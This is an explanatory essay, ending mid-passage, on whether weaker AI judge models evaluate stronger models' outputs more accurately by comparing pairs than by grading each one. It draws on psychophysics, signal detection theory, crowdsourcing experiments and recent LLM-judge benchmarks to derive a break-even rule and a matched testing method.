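# Whether comparing outputs is easier than grading them for weaker AI judges

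## The claim, and what "easier" can mean

Developers of AI systems often use one language model, the judge, to evaluate what another has written, because human checking is slow and expensive. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of judges that mark mathematics solutions, notes that this practice developed in settings where the judge was the stronger model. In an Alignment Forum post on weak supervision, Ansh points out that supervised learning relies heavily on a labeller who is more capable than the model in training, but future systems may be more capable than their human overseers. Researchers can study this problem now by letting a weaker model stand in for the human. A *weak judge*, in this sense, is a model that evaluates outputs of systems more capable than itself on the task. Many people hold that such a judge does better when it compares two outputs than when it grades each one.

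Suppose a small model has to check two answers from a stronger one about why a database loses records under heavy load. Each answer is several pages long, they attribute the loss to different parts of the code, and the small model could not have written either. Its operator can have it mark each answer out of 10, or have it read both and pick the better one. If it gives both answers a 7 but picks the second when comparing them, the comparison has separated two answers that the marks left tied. However, that choice may have been random, and it doesn't show whether either diagnosis is correct.

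### What each format asks for

*Grading*, also called pointwise or absolute evaluation, means judging one output on its own, by a score or a pass/fail verdict. *Comparison*, also called pairwise or relative evaluation, means judging which of two outputs to the same prompt is better. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang et al., 2024), a survey of model judges, represents the judge as a function $R = J(C_1, \ldots, C_n)$, where the $C_i$ are the candidate outputs and $R$ is the result. Grading has $n = 1$ and comparison has $n = 2$.

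*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) uses separate prompts for grading and comparing answers. The grading prompt contains a question and one answer, and asks for a short explanation followed by a rating from 1 to 10. It lists considerations such as accuracy and depth but doesn't define a 5 or an 8, so the judge has to supply the standard. The comparison prompt contains both answers, tells the judge to disregard their order and length, and asks for a single letter, either A or B for the better answer or C for a tie.

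A *tie* is a result that puts neither output ahead. Grades tie when the two numbers are equal. A comparison ties when the judge declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues also count a tie when the experimenter runs the comparison twice with the order swapped and the verdicts conflict. Such a conflict reflects the judge's instability rather than equal quality. Public arenas, where users vote between two models' responses, also allow draws, and the usual rating method treats them like draws in chess. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) question that interpretation in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*.

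Ties can outweigh every other factor in a test of comparing against grading. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), two responses received identical scores 67% of the time, whereas direct comparison by GPT-5 almost always favored one of them. The paper attributes much of the problem to coarse scores, and less to the judge being unable to tell the responses apart.

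*MENLO* (2025), a study of response quality in 47 languages, combined the formats by showing the judge two responses together and asking it to grade each one. This beat grading one response at a time by up to 18.0% on preference accuracy, and also beat grading with three worked examples. Some of the advantage credited to comparison may therefore come from seeing a second response, whether the judge grades the responses or picks the better one.

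### Where the claim comes from

The theory of comparison is nearly a century old. The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), wanted to measure things that have no physical yardstick, such as the excellence of handwriting specimens. An observer's impression of a specimen fluctuates from one occasion to the next, so the same pair will sometimes get opposite verdicts, and the proportion of verdicts each way shows how far apart the two specimens lie on a scale. One of Thurstone's remarks contains the germ of the modern argument. An observer in a generous mood thinks better of both specimens at once. A grade would carry the whole of that mood, while a comparison cancels whatever part of it the two specimens share. (He described the opposite effect too, in which a fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse.)

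Thurstone's scale, though, measures opinion. In *The Measurement of Value* he recalled coming to the problem by asking students which of two offences seemed more serious, instead of which of two weights seemed heavier, and he called his unit of measurement "frankly subjective". A diagnosis of a database fault is right or wrong regardless of how it seems to the judge, so a judge with a settled misconception can produce a very consistent Thurstone scale that doesn't measure correctness.

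In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players from human choices between pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. Contractors took three to five seconds per choice. The researchers wrote that they asked for choices mainly because, in their experience, people found it far easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently, especially in the robotics tasks and with new behaviours such as a backflip.

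That claim is narrower than the one people now apply to weak judges. The raters were human, and a layperson can recognise a good backflip without being able to program one. A judge can also be consistent without being accurate, for example by always picking the longer answer. Christiano and colleagues based the remark on experience. To measure the difference, they would have needed people to score clips as well as compare them.

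They ran one experiment on the two formats, but it used no human scores. A program with access to the true reward gave the learning algorithm either comparisons or exact totals. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the totals varied so much in scale that they were hard to fit. Neither format was consistently better on the Atari games. The experiment tested which label is easier to learn from, which is a separate question from which label is easier to get right, but later work has continued to mix the two questions. For instance, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says comparisons remain common in preference data because they are simple and map naturally onto probabilistic models of choice. They do fit those models well, but that isn't evidence about which label a judge is more likely to get right.

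Zheng and colleagues describe a trade-off for model judges. Grading may miss subtle differences between two answers, and its scores are likely to fluctuate more than pairwise results if the judge model changes. But comparison scales badly, because $n$ outputs make $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. A hundred outputs need 100 grades or 4,950 comparisons, or 9,900 comparisons if the judge has to see each pair in both orders.

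Their own data show a smaller difference between comparison and grading than one might expect. GPT-4 judged the answers of six models to 80 two-turn questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, judged samples of the same answers. On the first turn, when both GPT-4 and the human named a winner, they agreed 85% of the time whether GPT-4 compared the answers or graded them. Agreement was 66% for comparison and 60% for grading once ties and verdicts that depended on the order of the answers were included. Comparison's advantage thus came mostly from producing more votes in which both named a winner, 859 against 739 for grading. GPT-4 was also the strongest of the six models, and its verdicts were checked against human preferences, so the result is only loosely relevant to a weak judge that must determine whether an answer is correct.

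### Four claims in one word

"Easier" covers at least four claims in these discussions:

1. A comparison costs less time or computation than grading.
2. One comparison is more often right than one grade.
3. This gain in accuracy is larger for weaker judges.
4. Comparisons are enough for the decision that the overseer has to take.

Any of these can hold while another fails. Most of what follows is about accuracy and how it varies with the judge's strength, since those are the parts experiments can settle.

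**Cost.** For two outputs there is little in it. Grading takes two calls and reads each answer once; a comparison takes one call and also reads each answer once, or twice if the experimenter swaps the order. The more useful quantity is the cost of reaching a given reliability. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) had two judge models evaluate six candidate pieces of advice in each of 300 situations. Their verdicts correlated at 0.71 when they compared candidates directly and at 0.36 when they scored each candidate separately. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of $k$ judgments when a single one has reliability $r$:

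$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Raising reliability to 0.8 takes about seven calls per candidate from 0.36, but only 1.6 from 0.71. That large reduction applied to the particular attributes being trained in the study. For the general quality of the advice, separate scores already had a reliability of 0.59 or 0.78, depending on which candidates the judges scored, so the same formula gives about three calls or barely more than one.

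**Accuracy.** Two judges can agree and both be wrong, so a test of accuracy needs an answer that the experimenter knows and the judge does not. Sandwiching experiments are set up this way. The test also needs a measure that applies to both grading and comparing, because a wrong grade can still put two answers in the right order. For example, a judge that gives a 7 to an answer that should get an 8 still ranks it above a worse answer that it gives a 5. The usual solution is to rank the answers by grade and count the pairs in the right order, with a tie counting as half.

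Comparison does not always do better in such tests. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) had models rate texts for qualities such as grandstanding, and found that grading tended to work better than comparison and was cheaper. Each grade was an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, which preserves distinctions that are lost when a grade is a single whole number. Much of comparison's advantage in other tests may come from grades being rounded in this way.

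Pooling can also mislead in the other direction, by making comparison look easier than it is. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes an experiment by Raina and Gales in which ChatGPT-3.5 estimated the difficulty of 658 reading-comprehension questions. The rank correlation with true difficulty was 0.404 from comparisons and 0.183 from direct estimates. But ranking 658 items requires many comparisons, and a large pool of unreliable comparisons can beat a single grade even if one comparison is no better than one grade.

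**Weaker judges.** Weak judges may not be the ones that gain most from comparing answers instead of grading them. The argument that they are extends a hope Ansh mentions in connection with AI oversight, that verification is generally easier than generation. A model too weak to write the answer may still be able to check it, and one without a stable standard for an 8 may still be able to use a second answer as a reference point. But the order of the answers can change the verdict in a comparison, and weak judges may be more prone to this. When Zheng and colleagues presented pairs of very similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 returned the same verdict 65.0% of the time, GPT-3.5 46.2% and Claude-v1 23.8%. Grading avoids this problem because the judge sees one answer at a time. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), comparison beat scoring for both judges tested, by a wider margin for the stronger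 one.

Whether a comparison is enough depends on the decision it has to support. An operator who has to send a customer one of the two database answers can act on a comparison. Deciding whether anyone should run the proposed fix takes more, because the better of two wrong diagnoses is still wrong. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which both answers are wrong. A logic puzzle says that oranges cost more than apples and less than bananas, and asks whether bananas then cost more than both. Two assistants wrongly answered "false". GPT-4 called both answers accurate and chose the second as clearer, although it solved the puzzle correctly when asked on its own. It might well have erred in grading them too. But even a faultless judge could only have chosen A, B or "tie", and none of those means that both answers are wrong.

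More comparisons of the same kind do not help. Under the Bradley-Terry model, which turns many comparisons into one strength score per item, the probability that output $i$ beats output $j$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so comparisons cannot fix where "acceptable" begins. Thurstone's scale has the same limit because its zero point is arbitrary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) applies this point to reward models, which learn from comparisons to score outputs during training. Their loss trains them to rank one response above another, but never directly to recognise a good one. *SoK* (2026), a review of automated grading of legal answers, describes attorneys whose comparisons recovered the order of quality levels almost perfectly while their rubric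 scores barely did. It still concludes that comparison, as used today, suits leaderboards better than exams, partly because an exam has to judge each answer against stated criteria.

Several projects restore the missing threshold for acceptability. Annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) could mark that neither response was valid, and voters in LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* could call both bad. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) adds an "outside option" and treats any response that scores below it as unacceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) drops the forced choice and had 20 participants mark each of three responses as acceptable or not. They accepted 625 of 963 responses, or nearly two of every three, so picking a single winner would typically have hidden a second acceptable response.

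All of these require the judge to hold an output against a standard, which comparison was meant to avoid. A model also may not use the extra option when it should. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models selection problems with a "none of the above" answer. No model chose that answer when a valid option existed, but when none did, GPT-5.2 chose it 61% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 3%. The models were choosing among options rather than judging another model's work, but a weak judge that has to reject two plausible answers at once faces a similar task.

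## Predicting which format a judge will find easier

A judge that fails a good answer may have set its standard too high or misread the answer. Comparing two answers removes the effect of a bad standard but doesn't prevent misreading. Which format suits a judge therefore depends on how much of each error it makes, and a simple model of those errors can predict it.

### A model of the judge's errors

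Let $q$ be the true quality of an answer and $g$ the grade that the judge gives it. Then

$$g = q + b + e$$

The term $b$ is the *shared error*, which affects all answers to a question equally. For example, a judge that expects every diagnosis of a database fault to come with a tested patch will mark down all the diagnoses by about the same amount. The term $e$ is the *answer-specific error*, such as failing to notice that one diagnosis attributes the fault to a lock the program never takes. Suppose that $b$ is drawn independently for each question and $e$ for each answer, that the two are independent of each other, and that both are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviations $s_b$ and $s_e$.

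A pass/fail grade sets the answer against a pass mark. The distance between the answer's true quality and that mark is the *margin to the standard*, $m$. If the answer deserves to pass, the judge passes it whenever $m + b + e > 0$. The variances of independent errors add, so $b + e$ has standard deviation $\sqrt{s_b^2 + s_e^2}$, and

$$P(\text{grade right}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{s_b^2 + s_e^2}}\right)$$

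where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. By symmetry, the formula also covers an answer that lies $m$ below the mark and deserves to fail.

Now put two answers side by side. The true difference between them is the *quality gap*, $D$, and the judge picks the better one whenever

$$g_1 - g_2 = D + (b - b) + (e_1 - e_2) > 0$$

The shared error cancels, like the mood of Thurstone's generous observer. The answer-specific errors do not, because the judge may misread either answer, and their difference has variance $2s_e^2$. So

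$$P(\text{comparison right}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{\sqrt{2s_e^2}}\right)$$

Since $\Phi$ always rises with its argument, comparison is the more accurate format when its argument is the larger one. Rearranging gives the break-even point:

$$\frac{D}{m} > \sqrt{\frac{2s_e^2}{s_b^2 + s_e^2}}$$

The right-hand side is close to 0 when nearly all the error is shared, and reaches $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, when none is. If the gap between the answers is more than 1.41 times the margin, comparison is easier regardless of how much of the error is shared. If the gap and the margin are equal, comparison is easier only when $s_b$ is larger than $s_e$.

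The cases below are illustrations with invented numbers.

| Case | $s_b$ | $s_e$ | $D$ | $m$ | Break-even $D/m$ | Comparison right | Grade right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable standard, careful reading | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 92% | 81% |
| Same judge, answers close in quality | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.63 | 56% | 81% |
| Steady standard, careless reading | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.39 | 76% | 84% |

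A judge that reads well but has a poor idea of what counts as a pass gains 11 points from comparing. If the two answers are nearly equal in quality, the same judge's comparisons are little better than chance, but its grades are as good as before because a pass/fail verdict doesn't depend on how close another answer is. A judge that has a steady standard but often misses mistakes does worse by comparing, even when the gap between the answers is as large as the margin, because it has two answers to misread instead of one.

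Comparing outputs helps when a judge's standard is too strict or too lenient, but it doesn't help the judge detect mistakes it would otherwise miss. Suppose a database driver retries failed writes, and a diagnosis overlooks this. A weak judge that lacks this information will pass the diagnosis when grading and may well prefer it when comparing. This weakens the popular claim that weak judges should compare, because missing mistakes is a large part of what makes a judge weak.

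If the judge grades both answers and the operator subtracts one grade from the other, $b$ cancels there too. So the model gives comparison an edge over pass/fail verdicts, but not over ranking the answers by their grades. A side-by-side comparison can beat that ranking only because of something outside the model. The judge's standard might drift between grading calls, or coarse grades might produce ties, and comparison could then do better without the judge becoming more discerning. Seeing both answers might also improve the judge's discernment by helping it read each one better.

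### The advantage comparison has at equal skill

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate the quality of an observer's evidence from the standard the observer applies to it. The theory began with tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise. In a *yes/no task*, the observer gets one stimulus and says whether it contains the signal, which corresponds to grading one answer pass or fail. In a *forced-choice task*, the observer gets two stimuli, exactly one of which contains the signal, and picks that one, which corresponds to comparing a right answer with a wrong one.

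The theory describes the observer with two numbers. Sensitivity, written $d'$ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average evidence from signals and the average evidence from noise, in units of the standard deviation they share. The criterion is the level of evidence above which the observer says yes. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, stress that the percentage of correct yes/no responses depends on both. One of their examples is quality-control inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because they call items faulty less readily. Their ability to tell good items from bad may not have changed. In the error model, this change in criterion is a drift in the inspector's standard.

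Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* compares the two tasks for an observer whose evidence is equally good in both. In the yes/no task, the best neutral criterion is halfway between the two averages, $d'/2$ from each, so the observer is right with probability $\Phi(d'/2)$. In the forced-choice task, the observer picks the stimulus with the stronger evidence. The difference in evidence between the two stimuli has mean $d'$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so the observer is right with probability $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$. Georgeson's university course notes, *Sensitivity and Bias*, give the same conversions.

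| Sensitivity $d'$ | Choosing between one right and one wrong answer | Unbiased pass/fail verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 60% |
| 1 | 76% | 69% |
| 2 | 92% | 84% |
| 3 | 98% | 93% |

A judge should therefore do somewhat better at comparing than at grading, even if it discerns nothing more when it compares. The forced choice is an easier question because the judge can assume that exactly one answer is right. The error model gives the same result. If the right answer is as far above the pass mark as the wrong one is below it, then $D = 2m$, and a ratio of 2 is past the break-even point for every mix of errors.

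A difference between 76% accuracy on comparisons and 69% on pass/fail verdicts therefore needs no further explanation. Under these assumptions, the difference peaks at about 8 percentage points, when $d'$ is near 1.7. A larger difference suggests either that the judge's pass mark is misplaced or that its evidence is better when it sees two answers.

Georgeson has an invented example that shows how much a misplaced pass mark can hide. Doctors looking for tumours in X-ray plates are right on 80% of the plates with tumours and 80% of those without. A machine is right on 98% of the plates with tumours but only 62% of the rest. Both are right 80% of the time overall. Sensitivity comes from the hit rate $H$ (tumours correctly reported) and the false-alarm rate $F$ (tumours reported where there are none):

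$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. This gives 1.68 for the doctors and 2.36 for the machine, which is better at telling the plates apart but too ready to report a tumour. Asked to choose between one plate with a tumour and one without, the doctors should be right 88% of the time and the machine 95%.

The machine's makers could also correct its bias without comparison. The bias is the same on every plate, so they could raise the threshold for reporting a tumour, which would increase the machine's yes/no accuracy from 80% to about 88%. Raising the pass mark would likewise correct a model judge that is too lenient by the same amount on every question. Comparison helps most when a judge's standard is too high on one question and too low on the next, because moving the pass mark can't correct that.

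When a judge gives numerical grades, an operator can use them to predict how accurately it will compare answers, without running any comparisons. Landy shows that forced-choice accuracy equals the area under the ROC curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the criterion moves from strict to lenient. Here, this area is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher grade than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If side-by-side comparisons of the same answers are more accurate than this, seeing the second answer probably helped the judge. Otherwise, the grades already contained the information that the comparisons provided.

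These forecasts rest on assumptions that often fail. Landy notes that people in forced-choice experiments tend to favour one of the two positions, much as model judges do, which makes them less accurate than predicted. Stanislaw and Todorov regard the assumption that signals and noise vary equally as particularly suspect. Pooling verdicts across questions can also make the forecast too low for comparisons between two answers to the same question. If the judge's standard shifts from question to question, the pooled hit and false-alarm rates understate its sensitivity, but these shifts cancel out when both answers are to the same question.

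### Can a comparison contain more than two grades?

Comparisons computed from grades can't support better estimates than the grades themselves do. Two grades already show which output scored higher, along with other information. The data-processing inequality is the theorem of information theory that no manipulation of a set of data can add to what the data reveal about the thing measured. This doesn't show that comparing can never beat grading, because it covers only comparisons computed from grades.

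The theorem is sound, but it covers only comparisons computed from grades. A judge that looks at two answers together makes a new observation, which has its own errors. Turning an impression into a number can add noise that a direct comparison avoids. For example, most people can see which of two circles is bigger, even if they would struggle to say whether either fills 30% or 40% of a box.

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), Shah, Parekh and colleagues tested this with people. They set up seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small jobs for pay, and recruited 100 workers for each. Each worker was randomly assigned one of two versions. In the scoring version, workers entered a number for each item, such as the age of a person in a photograph or the number of misspelled words in a paragraph. In the comparison version, they saw items in pairs and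 picked the one with the higher value.

The researchers converted each worker's scores into comparisons of consecutive items and counted each tie as half an error. Five of the tasks had known answers, but the taglines and the search results did not, so "error" for those tasks means the rate at which workers disagreed with one another.

A year later, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) reported different figures for the same seven tasks. Each cell below gives the figure for comparing first, then the figure for scoring.

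| Task | Error, 2014 | Error, 2015 | Median time, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% / 18% | 6% / 17% | 98 s / 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% / 17% | 13% / 17% | 31 s / 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% / 46% | 17% / 20% | 84 s / 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% / 31% | 20% / 29% | 66 s / 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% / 27% | 31% / 35% | 105 s / 185 s |
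| Quality of product taglines | 29% / 31% | 44% / 42% | 251 s / 342 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% / 46% | 40% / 42% | 144 s / 525 s |

The 2015 figures are the ones to cite from this experiment. They put comparison ahead in six of the seven tasks, by between 2 and 11 points, and behind for taglines. The 2014 figures put it ahead in all seven, with a 29-point lead for distances that shrinks to 3 points in the 2015 figures.

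Even so, the result goes beyond what the error model predicts. Each converted comparison came from two scores by the same worker, so any constant tendency to guess high or low had already cancelled out. The 11-point gain for circles must have another cause, presumably tied scores, standards that drifted during the task, or noise in putting a number on an area. Spelling fits the model better. A worker who doesn't know how to spell a word will miss the mistake in either format, and comparison helped less with spelling than with any other task with known answers.

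Spelling is also the closest of the seven tasks to what a weak judge does when it looks for mistakes in a stronger model's work. Workers got 40% of the spelling comparisons wrong, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, reanalyzed six of the seven tasks. They tested whether 2,017 direct comparisons and 1,671 comparisons converted from scores could have come from the same underlying probabilities, and rejected this with a p-value of 0.003. The test treats every response as independent, although each worker gave several, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests. The result shows only that the two kinds of data differ, not which is more accurate.

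Comparison workers seem to have finished sooner largely because they gave about half as many answers as scoring workers. About 300 people in this retest did the comparison versions of the six tasks and made 2,017 comparisons, or between six and seven each. Scoring workers had to score every item in a task, and the tasks averaged about twelve items. A single comparison took about as long as a single score. For the photographs, workers made five comparisons in 31 seconds and ten age estimates in 70 seconds, which is six or seven seconds per answer.

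All of these subjects were people answering questions about quantities such as ages and distances. The experiments show that grades can contain less information than comparisons, but it would take experiments on language models to establish that a model's comparisons are better than its grades.

### How much less noise does a comparison need?

A single comparison yields one bit, while a score out of 100 can take a hundred values. An operator who wants to know how good the items are, as well as their order, might learn more from scores even if comparisons contain fewer errors. Shah and colleagues analysed this trade-off in both papers.

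Their setting has $d$ items with true qualities between $-B$ and $B$, and a budget of $n$ judgments spread evenly over the items or over the pairs. A score is the true quality plus normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. A comparison follows Thurstone's model, in which the judge sees the difference between two qualities plus normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma_o$, and reports only its sign. The measure of success is the *minimax risk*: the error of the best possible estimation method on the set of true qualities that is hardest for it. For scores, the squared error per item is exactly

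$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}$$

For comparisons, Shah and colleagues proved in 2014 that when $n$ is large enough it lies between two bounds:

$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \;\le\; \text{error per item} \;\le\; \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

with

$$\kappa = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\left(1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\right)$$

The factor $\kappa$ is the probability that the judge orders the best and worst possible items correctly, times the probability that it orders them incorrectly. It is very small when the judge almost never confuses them. A small $\kappa$ makes the upper bound worse because the distance between two items is estimated from how often the judge's choice between them changes. If one item wins every comparison, the results show that it is better but not how much better.

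Both formats have the same factor $d/n$, and this is the most useful part of the result. Doubling the budget halves the guaranteed error for scores and halves both bounds for comparisons. So, once there is enough data for the theorem to apply, the choice of format depends on the noise levels and the range of qualities, and doesn't change with the number of items or judgments. Comparisons are certain to have the lower minimax risk if

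$$\frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\sigma_o^2 < \sigma_c^2$$

and scores are certain to have it if

$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\sigma_o^2 > \sigma_c^2$$

Almost every real judge falls between these conditions. Since $\kappa$ is never more than 1/4, comparisons are certain to be better only if the noise in scores is at least nine times the noise in comparisons, or about a hundred times if $\sigma_o$ equals $B$. Scores are certain to be better only if the noise in comparisons is more than seventy times the noise in scores. The 2015 paper proves a version of the result for a broader family of models, but Shah and colleagues leave the exact boundary to future work.

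The theorem also assumes that a comparison and a score each use one judgment from the budget, although a model judge must read two answers to make a comparison. It further assumes that the true qualities sum to zero, so it doesn't cover an item's distance from a pass mark.

The researchers also checked the trade-off on their own data for the three tasks that allowed it. They drew five workers at random from each version, estimated the true values from their answers, and repeated this 100 times. For spelling, the squared error was nearly the same for comparisons (0.358) and scores (0.350). Comparisons did better on piano notes (0.444 against 0.508) and much better on distances (0.168 against 0.330). Comparisons also recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks, including spelling, so they can be better for ranking items even when they are no better for estimating the items' values.

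The result for distances needs some caution. The Kendall rank correlation between the true distances and those estimated from scores was 0.085, which means the estimates put only about 54% of pairs in the right order. That fits the 46% error rate in the 2014 paper, but the 2015 paper reports the same correlation alongside an error rate of 20%. A few wild guesses may have distorted the pooled estimates while leaving most individual pairs in order, or one of the numbers may be wrong.

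### Measuring the errors of a particular judge

Given how loose the theoretical boundary is, Shah and colleagues advise collecting a few judgments in each format on items with known answers and measuring the noise. For a judge that grades on a numerical scale, the error model shows how to do this for the grades. Experts establish the true quality of several answers to each of a set of questions, using the judge's scale. Subtracting the true quality from the judge's grade gives the error on each answer. If the judge marks three answers to one question 1, 2 and 3 points too low, the average of 2 points is mostly shared error, and the scatter around it is answer-specific.

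When a judge grades $k$ answers to each of many questions, the variance of its errors within a question (dividing by $k - 1$), averaged over the questions, estimates $s_e^2$. The variance of the questions' average errors estimates $s_b^2 + s_e^2/k$, so subtracting the estimate of $s_e^2/k$ gives an estimate of $s_b^2$. An average error that is the same on every question adds to neither variance, and the operator can remove it by moving the pass mark.

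These two numbers predict how the judge will compare only if it reads an answer as well in a pair as it does alone. The circles suggest that people sometimes do better in pairs. A long second answer might also distract a model. It is safer to measure the noise in side-by-side comparisons directly, and to use the break-even rule in a form that doesn't assume where the noise comes from:

$$\frac{D}{m} > \frac{\sigma_o}{\sigma_c}$$

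Here $\sigma_o$ is the noise in the judge's comparisons and $\sigma_c$ is the total noise in its grades. In the error model, $\sigma_o^2 = 2s_e^2$ and $\sigma_c^2 = s_b^2 + s_e^2$, which gives the earlier formula. The operator still needs typical values of $D$ and $m$ for the answers the judge will see, and these can differ greatly from those in a test set. A judge that compares well when one answer is good and the other is terrible may gain little from comparing when both answers come from the same strong model.

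## Testing both formats on the same judge and the same answers

The break-even rule requires measuring the noise in a judge's grades and the noise in its comparisons. An operator can't take these two measurements from different papers, because the judges, the answers and the standard of truth will all differ. In a *matched test*, the same judge grades and compares the same answers, and the experimenter scores both sets of verdicts against the same truth.

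### How to run a matched test

1. Fix the judge, its settings, the questions and the answers. The answers should be of the kind the judge will see in use, since a few obviously bad ones make any judge look good.
2. Establish which of two answers is better without consulting the judge, for example by running the code, asking an expert, or planting a mistake in a correct answer.
3. Collect the grades one answer at a time and the comparisons in separate calls, with the same criteria in both prompts.
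4. Show every pair in both orders.
5. Turn the grades into implied comparisons, with equal grades as ties.
6. Report wins, losses and ties for each format, and state how the final figure treats ties.
7. Count only pairs of answers to the same question.
8. Put an interval around the difference between the formats, treating the question as the unit instead of the pair.

The usual final figure is *effective pairwise accuracy*. If the judge orders $W$ pairs correctly and $L$ incorrectly, and ties $T$, it is

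$$\frac{W + T/2}{W + T + L}$$

A tie earns half a point because an operator who picks between tied answers at random will be right half the time.

Another model's verdicts are a poor substitute for the truth, because models share mistakes. Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, had 12 open models judge replies to hateful posts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When choosing the more coherent of two replies to the same post, OLMo 2 32B had a kappa of 0.76 with Llama 3.3 70B but only 0.21 with human experts. OLMo would therefore have looked like a much better judge if it had been tested against Llama's verdicts instead of the experts'.

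The interval matters because pairs from one question are not independent. Four answers make six pairs, and a judge that misunderstands the question will probably get several of them wrong together. If each question supplies $m$ pairs, and the verdicts within a question correlate at $c$, the variance of the measured accuracy is larger than for independent pairs by the factor

$$1 + (m - 1)c$$

In an invented example, a judge compares six pairs of answers for each of 100 questions and has a measured accuracy of 80%, with a correlation of 0.3 between results on the same question. The correlation multiplies the variance of the accuracy estimate by 2.5, so the 600 pairs give as much information as 240 independent ones. This widens the 95% confidence interval from about 3 percentage points either side to about 5.

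A *cluster bootstrap* accounts for this without an estimate of $c$. The experimenter draws questions at random with replacement, keeps all the pairs for each question drawn, and computes the difference in accuracy between the formats. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences is the interval. Using the same draw for both formats matters because a hard question usually lowers both accuracies, so its effect partly cancels out of the difference.

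### How the treatment of ties changes the result

Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026), in *PERSEVALBENCH*, ran a test close to this design. Their judges decided whether an assistant had properly used what a user told it earlier. In one example, a user insists on a fully online college programme, then gets predictable working hours and agrees that a hybrid programme would be fine. The correct response accounts for this change, while the incorrect one still excludes programmes that aren't fully online.

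The benchmark has 403 such pairs. Each has one correct response and one with a planted error, and the two are meant to be otherwise similar. Human annotators checked 100 of the errors and confirmed 88, and the researchers corrected the other 12. Five language models then graded each response from 1 to 5 for how appropriately it used the conversation, and compared the two responses in each pair in both orders.

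The correct response got a strictly higher grade in 63.0% of pairs. The grades tied in 35.9%, which leaves about 1.1% where the incorrect response got the higher grade. When the models compared the two responses, they picked the correct one 89.0% of the time.

The 26-point gap between comparison (89.0%) and grading (63.0%) depends partly on how ties and order-dependent choices are scored. The 63.0% counts every tied grade as an error. The 89.0% is an average over the two orders, so a judge that picks whichever response comes first is right once and wrong once, and scores half a point. The judges picked the same response in both orders in 90.5% of pairs. The other 9.5% therefore contributed 4.75 points to the 89.0%, so the judges were right in both orders in about 84.3% of pairs and wrong in both in about 6.3%.

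The table applies the same rule to tied grades and to comparisons that changed with the order.

| Ties and order conflicts | Grading | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as errors | 63.0% | 84.3% | Comparison ahead by 21 points |
| Counted as half | 81.0% | 89.0% | Comparison ahead by 8 points |
| Left out | 98.3% | 93.1% | Grading ahead by 5 points |

The same verdicts can support a large advantage for comparison, a modest one, or an advantage for grading. The middle row is the right one for an operator who must pick one of the two responses. Leaving ties out makes sense when the judge can pass undecided pairs to a person, but then the share of pairs it decides matters as much as its accuracy. The grades decided only 64% of the pairs, and these were probably the easier ones.

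The 8 points may still overstate how much comparison helps the judges tell answers apart, because some of the ties probably come from the five-point scale. Ties rose to 50.5% when a response relied on outdated information or gave a preference the wrong weight. A finer grading method would have to put about 72% of the tied pairs in the right order to match comparison overall, since $(89.0 - 63.0)/35.9 = 0.724$.

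Liu and colleagues warn that the 89.0% is not evidence that the models can judge a response by itself. When the models judged single responses, Kimi K2.5 identified 66.5% of the errors, the highest share among the models with published results, but also found fault with 24.6% of the correct responses.

### Recovering what coarse grades lose

A longer grading scale may not reduce ties much, because the judge may not use most of its values. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 graded responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. Rounding its grades to a 20-step scale raised the tie rate only from 65.1% to 65.2%.

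The grade a model prints also hides how close it came to printing another one. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so an operator with access to these probabilities can average over all the grades the judge might have given:

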